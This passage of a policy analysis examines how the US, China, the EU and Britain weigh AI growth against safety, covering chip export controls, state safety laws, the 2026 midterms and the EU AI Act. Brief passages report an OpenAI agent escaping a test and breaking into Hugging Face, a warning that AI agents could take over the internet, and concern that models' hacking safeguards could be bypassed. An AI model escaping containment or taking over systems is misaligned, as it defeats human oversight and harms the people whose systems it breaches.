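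In April 2023, the House committee on competition with China held a war game about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which its members acted as the president's advisers. Afterwards the chairman, Mike Gallagher, called for faster arms deliveries to Taiwan and complained that businesses were not taking the danger seriously. He treated the economic damage as something to prepare for, not as a reason to stay out of a war. However, one politician's conclusions from a game about Taiwan are weak evidence about AI.

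Players in all these exercises cannot lose an election or their savings, and chip companies do not lobby them. A player who pauses loses only one turn. Players who came to learn about AI risk may be unusually cautious, while others may race because winning is fun. Organisers also choose the scenario, and it often makes the danger more obvious than it would be in real life.

Even so, Pauly (2018) found in records of American war games from 1958 to 1972 that the officials and officers who played were very unwilling to use nuclear weapons, much as real leaders have been. But officials don't always act on what they learn from a game. In September 1964, senior American officials played Sigma II, a war game in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later.

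## Chip sales to China as a test of revenue against security

American policy on selling AI chips to China shows what officials do when actual revenue is at stake. Export controls aim to deny technology to a rival, so this case is evidence about how governments weigh growth against great-power conflict, and not direct evidence about safety restrictions.

### From a ban to a 15% fee

In October 2022, the Biden administration barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the equipment to make them, without a licence. The Commerce Department said China was using advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Officials knew the controls would reduce sales, because Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, had warned weeks earlier that new licence requirements could cost it about $400 million in revenue in one quarter.

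Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed just within the limits. The government banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. Reuters' *Nvidia scores US export licence win, clears path for AI chip sales* (2025) reports that the H20 brought in $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, when China supplied 12.5% of the company's revenue.

The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. The administration reversed the ban in July. It began to issue licences in August, the same week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. In return for the licences, the government expected 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia was still waiting for a regulation that set out this payment.

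By then, the Chinese government had told companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*, about 700,000 chips sat idle. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the new licences, so a 15% share would have come to $9 million.

### The H200 decision

In December 2025, Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. The government's share rose to 25%. Days earlier, Congress had dropped the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that the White House and Nvidia had lobbied against the act, while Microsoft and Amazon, which wanted the chips for their own use, had supported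 it.

Under the January 2026 rules, China could buy no more than half as many chips as American customers did, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) explains that sellers also had to show that exports would not reduce supply to American customers, and to have the chips tested in the United States. The government planned to collect its 25% as an import duty when the chips arrived from Taiwan for inspection, possibly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress may want to examine whether the government has the authority to take such payments.

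Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were "minimal".

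### Who held the chips back

CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the shortfall in H200 sales mainly to the Chinese government, which let several large internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each but refused large imports because it did not want to depend on American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His description is misleading if it suggests that Chinese companies did not want the chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost about $900,000 on China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Three Chinese companies had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the controls allow.

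Anonymous sources told CNA that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At an assumed $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts unless the company has not yet recorded most of them as sold. In August, Nvidia told investors that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). By November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

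### How much money was at stake

The table compares actual sales with what the approvals and requests might have brought in. The last two rows assume a price of $25,000 a chip, which is probably too high for chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

| Sales to China | Revenue for the companies | Government's share at the agreed rate |
|---|---|---|
| H20s, quarter to April 2025 | $4.6 billion | none |
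| H20s under the August 2025 licences | about $60 million | $9 million |
| First H200s, quarter to July 2026 | under $890 million | under $225 million |
| All 880,000 approved chips | $22 billion | $5.5 billion |
| All 3.4 million requested chips | $85 billion | $21 billion |

Even if every approved chip had sold, the government's share would have been about a thousandth of a year's federal revenue, and the companies' $22 billion would have been less than 0.1% of US GDP. The lasting safety restrictions in the historical cases had a similar annual cost, so the chip controls show only that the United States will give up sums of that size.

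The controls may have cost the American economy even less, because Nvidia found other buyers. Its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that only $2.4 billion of that came from China, all from less advanced chips. As long as customers elsewhere will buy every chip Nvidia can get made, refusing to sell to China costs little. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand, and Huang said in 2025 that China could become a $50 billion market within a few years.

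### Strategy or money

The administration argues on strategic grounds that selling some chips keeps China dependent on American technology. If Chinese companies can buy good Nvidia chips, they have less reason to buy from Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, which then has less money to develop better chips. Their programmers also keep writing software for Nvidia's systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration also argues the chips on sale are generations behind the latest ones.

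Estimates of Huawei's progress also seem to have influenced the H200 decision. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a report that White House officials thought a large Huawei system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia one, and that Huawei might make "a few million" of its chips in 2026. If that were right, a ban would lose sales without holding China back much. But Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably many years behind in chips, in which case withholding the H200 would hold China back more.

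Critics think the sales strengthen China's armed forces. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who used to work at the Defense Department, told NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had already reached China and that some were at military research organisations. If smuggling is that extensive, the export controls block fewer chips than they are written to block, and legal sales add less to China's existing supply.

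Other critics object to the reasons for the sales. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials worried the government was trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. Some evidence supports this concern. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision, and Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the Gain AI Act, accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat it.

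Neither revenue nor Chinese dependence on American chips fully explains the policy, which looks more like a compromise between officials who wanted to sell the chips and officials who wanted to withhold them. The 25% charge works against dependence because it makes Huawei's chips more attractive. The government also limited its revenue by capping the volume, approving only a quarter of the chips requested and withholding Blackwell chips, the most valuable ones.

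Trade talks are a third explanation. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need, and Lutnick described the return of the H20 as part of the deal to get the magnets back. CNA notes that the H200 decision also followed trade negotiations. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the Commerce Department put off restricting more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had made export controls a "bargaining chip". If Trump loosened the controls to keep factories supplied, he was protecting growth, even if the fee on the chips brings in almost nothing.

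### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. An October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this covered renting. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

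On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap, effective three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H200s. The department had approved more than a thousand times that number of chips for direct sale to China only months before.

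The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A change in which officials influenced the president could therefore explain the tightening just as well as a new view of the danger could.

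The rule soon affected business. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell chips. Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also halted some shipments to Chinese customers because the rule tightened controls on chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad.

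### The defence bill

Congress has been more consistent than the White House. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, despite opposition from Trump's adviser David Sacks, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In July, the Senate put a version of that bill, the AI Overwatch Act, into its draft of the annual defence bill. Nvidia and AMD then asked the administration to have the chip provisions removed, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* reports.

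The Senate had already adopted the chip provisions by November.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared three measures for the final defence bill, but they had not yet released its text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland describes the measures as follows:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' access to such chips in foreign data centres. Lau and colleagues had described an earlier draft as a permanent ban.
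- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would extend limits on chipmaking equipment to allied countries' companies, such as ASML of the Netherlands, after a period of negotiation.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law. They would cost American companies less than people in the debate suggest. Trump says he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, and the ban as Eastland describes it would still allow H200 sales. Foreign companies would bear much of the cost of the Match Act. One of them, ASML, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

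### How stable the choice has been

The Biden and Trump administrations have kept Nvidia's newest chips from China since 2022, despite the lost sales, but they have repeatedly changed which less advanced chips they allow. The government banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. In July 2025, Lutnick defended its sale by saying it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Five months later, Trump allowed the sale of a chip that Bessent describes as second-tier.

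The president could make each of these changes without a vote in Congress. A law would be harder to reverse, though the White House could still decide how strictly to enforce it. A president could also change a safety restriction without Congress if it depended on licences. Companies would keep lobbying after the restriction took effect, and a rival deciding whether to observe a similar limit would have to allow for a sudden change in US policy.

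The reversals also undermine the strategic case for selling. A Chinese company that built its systems around the H20 would have lost its supply overnight in April 2025. By Copeland's reasoning, the effect of trade depends on whether leaders expect to keep getting the goods, and China's leaders had good reason to doubt it. They limited imports and supported their own chipmakers, so the United States didn't get the dependence it wanted or much of the money.

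Because China refused most of the chips, nobody knows how the American government would have acted if the sales had brought in $20 billion a year. Companies and officials who relied on that income might have resisted the restrictions of November 2026 much harder. A president can stop new sales at any time but cannot recall chips that China already has.

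## What the United States has done about AI restrictions

The chip controls limit what American companies can sell to China. The federal government has put far fewer limits on what those companies can build at home, and in late 2026 it still relied mostly on voluntary promises.

### From compulsory reports to voluntary review

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. No known model had used that many calculations at the time. The order gave officials no power to stop a release, and the reports cost little to prepare.

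Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. He then told his agencies to plan how to sustain American dominance in AI (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for faster innovation and less federal scrutiny, but it also called for the government to test advanced models for national-security risks.

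In May 2026, the White House drafted an order for voluntary government reviews of new models, then postponed it. Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, attribute the draft to officials' growing anxiety about AI and national security, which a briefing from Anthropic had increased. On 2 June, Trump signed a version under which developers may give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026), the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

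Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration went further that month, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. Garekar explains that officials feared people could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking, and turned to export law because no federal law covered AI safety. Americans lost access too, so the move was in effect a safety restriction and not just a way to keep the models from other countries.

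This is the best evidence that the Trump administration will stop a leading company from selling a product that officials consider dangerous. But the administration lifted the controls within weeks, after lawmakers from both parties questioned their legal basis. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, so officials may have treated it more harshly than they would have treated a friendlier company. However, they also asked OpenAI in the same month to offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners.

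By July, the administration was considering an independent watchdog to vet new models, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That month, OpenAI admitted that one of its AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Attempts to override state laws

While federal rules stayed voluntary, the White House and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from writing mandatory ones. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

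Trump tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, this time by executive order. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. The administration argued that the country needed a single set of rules to keep pace with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, replied that an executive order could not block the states. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

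An executive order can't cancel a state law, but federal pressure may have helped weaken one in Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI.

In Utah, the White House intervened while the legislature was still considering an AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered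 it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it, and he plans to bring it back.

A desire for economic growth does not explain this letter well. The companies with the heaviest duties under HB 286 already had similar duties under a California law, so the Utah bill would have added little to their costs. The White House may have objected to the precedent, since fifty states could pass similar bills that differ in their details. It may also have doubted the danger or listened to companies that disliked any new rule.

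The case that overriding state AI laws would raise growth rests mainly on an industry estimate. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a technology trade group's estimate that the federal budget would gain about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. If the government collects about 17% of extra income in tax, output would have to be $3.3 trillion higher over the decade to produce that revenue, or a little under 1% of GDP. The group used its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Its estimate also covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it doesn't measure what a rule against catastrophes alone would cost.

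### The refusal of September 2026

When Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate enough autonomous agents to take over the internet. He asked companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. He also wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

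Trump rejected them over the next few days. The table sorts his reasons, using his remarks as reported by Garekar and by Superville and Tang.

| Reason | What Trump said | Evidence that there was more to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | The United States leads China and should stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins" | He turned down calls to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping and had let Nvidia sell China advanced chips |
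| Disbelief in the danger | The warnings were "a hoax", and robots would not take over the world | He accepted that some guardrails might be needed, and his officials had taken two models offline in June |
| Growth | Strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" | The White House had also opposed rules that would have cost little |

Rivalry was the reason Trump repeated most, but the Los Angeles Times reported that he privately worried about the stock market, which suggests a growth motive as well. The newspaper doesn't identify its source, so this is weaker evidence than his public remarks, but it fits other reports. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says he sees AI as critical for global competition and as an engine for the stock market. After the November elections, he wrote that he would work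 with states that wanted to get rich from AI, and that only foolish leaders would refuse such wealth (Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*).

If the report is right, his statements of disbelief are also harder to interpret, because a president who feared a market panic would have reason to call the danger a hoax whether or not he thought it was real.

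His allies stressed different reasons. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but thought losing the lead to China would threaten national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. Sacks also said that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anybody's permission. Companies could do that, but the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests why none would want to stop alone.

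On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies promised to have internal and outside auditors assess their safety. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the pace of development, though it leaves room for regulation later. Audits cost little, so a president who cared about growth or China could easily sign it. The accord also gave him something to show worried voters five weeks before an election.

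### Whether race talk is an excuse

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, gives examples of officials and companies citing the race with China to argue against regulation. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and OpenAI told the government that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri thinks such arguments persist because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story.

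Abiri then asks whether giving up safety rules would help even a government that cared only about national security. It would help only if the rules slowed innovation, dropping them produced a lasting lead, and the extra speed outweighed the added danger. He doubts all three. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that any lead would soon disappear.

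Someone who favors racing could draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because if the gap is so small, even a short delay could put China ahead. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a brief lead matters. It would matter little for most commercial uses of AI, but it might matter a great deal if the leader's systems could speed up its own research.

Some objections to particular rules have nothing to do with China. Matt Schruers, who runs the technology trade group, said that conflicting state laws would be hardest on small companies and might lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Cato Institute (2026), which favours free markets, argues that a safety law in one large state can become a national rule that nobody outside that state voted for. Neither argument shows that safety rules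 are bad policy, but people can make either one sincerely.

The dispute of September 2026 only partly fits Abiri's account. The president cited the race in refusing rules that the heads of several leading AI companies had just asked for. But the industry's political spending did not always match its leaders' statements. According to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that supports pro-AI candidates. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a group that wants more regulation. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, though he had many reasons besides AI.

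### Safety laws in the states

Several states have adopted mandatory safety rules despite federal pressure. The table compares two of these laws with the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act, which is before Congress.

| Law or bill | Main duties for developers | Who has lighter duties or none | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days | Developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less | In force since January 2026 |
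| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same, and universities doing research | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Utah HB 286 | Publish safety and child-protection plans; report incidents within 15 days | Developers earning less than $500 million a year | Failed; sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish information about models and plans for severe risks; report incidents; submit to independent review | Companies that only use other developers' tools | Under revision in the House |

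All four apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold Biden used. In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of the most advanced models.

None of the state laws limits how powerful a model may be or how fast a company may build it. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and let the state sue them over serious harm. He argued that the bill could hold back innovation and that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature first passed a version of its law that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

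These decisions are useful evidence because US states don't compete with China for military power, so rivalry with China should influence them less. Both states accepted rules that required paperwork but refused rules that might have delayed a product, as one would expect of governments that want protection but don't want a profitable industry to move elsewhere.

The threshold may also exempt increasingly dangerous systems as training requires less computation. At the slowest rate of improvement that Erdil and Besiroglu cite, a developer could, after five years, match a model at the threshold with about a thirteenth of the computation. A new company could then build an equally capable model without being covered by any of these laws.

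### The vote against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided local ballot measures on data centres. News reports of how many restrictions passed range from "more than 30" to over 40, partly because some counts were made early. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reported results against data centres in at least 33 of 41 places. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 33 restrictions out of 45 measures, with another six likely to pass.

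The other difficulty is that some measures favoured data centres, so voters opposed data centres by rejecting those measures. Bonatesta (2026) separates the two kinds of measure in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a full count for the election website Ballotpedia.

| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved complete bans | 5 |
| Approved partial bans, such as bans on large centres only | 12 |
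| Approved six-month pauses | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements against data centres | 2 |
| Rejected non-binding statements in favour | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning and other steps towards construction | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement for large developments | 1 |

Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 cases but approved only 27 measures. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding, so 31 have legal force. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the results were in Ohio. In six of those, voters rejected measures that would have helped data centres.

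In Texas, one of the main regions for data centres, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, after promising to halt new construction. Abbott had paused data-centre approvals in August. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

These results show that many people will reject AI investment, but mostly for reasons other than the danger of catastrophe. An organiser in Florida told Capital B that people on their doorsteps almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) finds that the most common rule was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts, and that communities also worried about water, noise and lost farmland. In Texas, opponents complained that data centres created too few jobs and paid too little tax to justify their subsidies.

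A town that bans a data centre also gives up very little national growth. It avoids the noise and water use, while most of the profits would have gone to shareholders elsewhere. The same voters might decide differently if a national ban threatened their own savings or jobs.

Local bans could still slow AI development, whatever voters' reasons for supporting them, because developers need data centres to train new models. The investment bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the capacity due to open in 2028 at risk. But they are a poor substitute for safety rules. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column in which the journalist Casey Newton noted that companies could build in other states or countries, or even in space. A company could also train a dangerous model in an existing data centre.

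### How far AI decided the election

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters could name several major factors, so this does not mean that AI decided the election for most of them. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth out of eleven, ahead of only climate change, and in several NBC exit polls it ranked last, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption.

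People who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote for Democrats, but many of them might have done so anyway. Fuel prices had risen after Trump began a war with Iran, and analysts think this turned some Republicans away from their party. The vote was good evidence that opposing data centres did not hurt a candidate, but much weaker evidence that anyone lost a seat by supporting them.

Politicians may still act as though AI decided the election. A few days after the vote, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national halt to data-centre construction, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026).

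### The market fall

KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports that share prices generally rose the day after the election, although shares in some companies that rent out AI computing power fell by around a tenth. On 5 November, the Nasdaq fell by 5.5%, its worst day in 19 months. The S&P 500 fell by 4.4% and an index of chipmakers by 12%.

Fear of regulation was probably not the only cause. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq ended the day nearly 12% below its record close of 6 October. More than half of that decline came before the sell-off, when the index must already have been about 7% below the record. Interest rates had risen since the summer, and investors were beginning to doubt that AI companies would earn back what they had spent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks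 Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) notes that market coverage did not establish the election as the only cause.

The fall nevertheless resembled the jolt Trump had reportedly feared. *Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks* (2026) reports that he didn't mention the fall at his public appearance that day, when he sat at a desk with a red hat that read "VETO". The fall also gave the incoming Democrats an early idea of what restricting AI might cost. Nothing in the reports suggests they dropped their plans because of it.

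### The next Congress and the veto

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the leading bill on catastrophic risk, in July 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to plan for severe risks and submit to independent review. In return, it would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would make the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal matters (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

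After the election, Trahan began to rewrite it. An outline of 19 November would make federal law a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add audits for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Several other safety bills have support from both parties. One would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and let the government step in if a system was causing harm. But Giella (2026) notes in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked a similar Republican bill in September. Congress has moved faster on electricity. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permit rules and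 protect households from paying for data centres' power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They can pass a bill in the House on their own, but they would normally need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which means up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes.

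Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. An investment strategist quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects him to immediately veto any national halt to data centres. A bill on the most advanced models may be more likely to become law. Shakeel Hashim of the AI policy newsletter Transformer predicts that Congress will pass one in early 2027 and says Trump might even sign it.

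Trump would have a reason to bargain, because the state laws he wants to cancel will remain in force if he vetoes every bill. Trahan's new version gives him less to bargain for, since companies would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state rules. To get the single national standard he has asked for, he would probably have to accept federal safety rules strong enough that Democrats would give up the state ones.

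## What China, the European Union and Britain have done, and the US–China talks

American leaders can cite competition with China when they refuse to restrict AI. European leaders can't easily do the same, so if they loosen AI rules, they are probably seeking growth, unless lobbyists or the United States pressured them. China is also in the AI race, but its leaders don't face competitive elections or need an independent legislature's consent, so its rules reflect their preferences fairly directly.

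### The European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" purposes, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, must test it, keep records and let humans oversee it. These rules mainly protect people from discrimination and faulty products. The act also covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. If training one of these models took more than 10^25 calculations, its developer must report serious incidents and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times as high.

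The rules for general-purpose models nearly disappeared before the act became law. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France proposed such rules and within 18 months joined Germany and Italy in opposing them. In the meantime, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that compliance costs could "kill Mistral". In late 2023, the three governments asked for voluntary self-regulation so that European companies could "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". They won some exemptions for openly shared models, but the final act kept binding duties.

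Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, revived the argument about growth in September 2024 with a report to the European Commission on Europe's competitiveness. He noted that disposable income per person had grown almost twice as fast in the United States as in the EU since 2000. He blamed Europe's weak technology sector for much of the productivity gap, and listed the AI Act among the rules that burden young companies. A year later, he called for a pause in the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

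The EU then postponed those rules. A package of amendments known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed them until December 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028. Besides its economic reason for the delay, the Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. It expected its digital reforms as a whole, including the AI changes, to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, which is less than 0.03% of one year's EU output. The estimate leaves out any products that companies would have delayed or cancelled, so the true gain may be larger, but nobody has shown that it is.

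The Omnibus left the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in place. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide sales. It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer if it refuses. No American state has a comparable power over the most advanced models.

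The EU thus delayed rules that would have burdened banks, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, and kept the rules on catastrophic risks. The rules it kept apply to few companies, most of them American. Keeping them slows Europe's growth little unless developers respond by withholding their products. Apple and Meta have both held back AI features in Europe and blamed EU regulations, though not only the AI Act. A stronger test of whether the EU would give up growth for safety will come if the Commission has to decide whether to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use.

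### Britain

Before it won the July 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first legislative programme. It had not introduced a bill when *From Turing to Tomorrow* came out in 2025, and still had not by late 2026.

Ministers have meanwhile talked a lot about growth. When the government launched its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it used an International Monetary Fund estimate to claim that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade, or about 1.6% of GDP. That gain would come from people using AI throughout the economy, so a law that bound a handful of developers would hardly reduce it, unless those developers kept their products or investment out of Britain.

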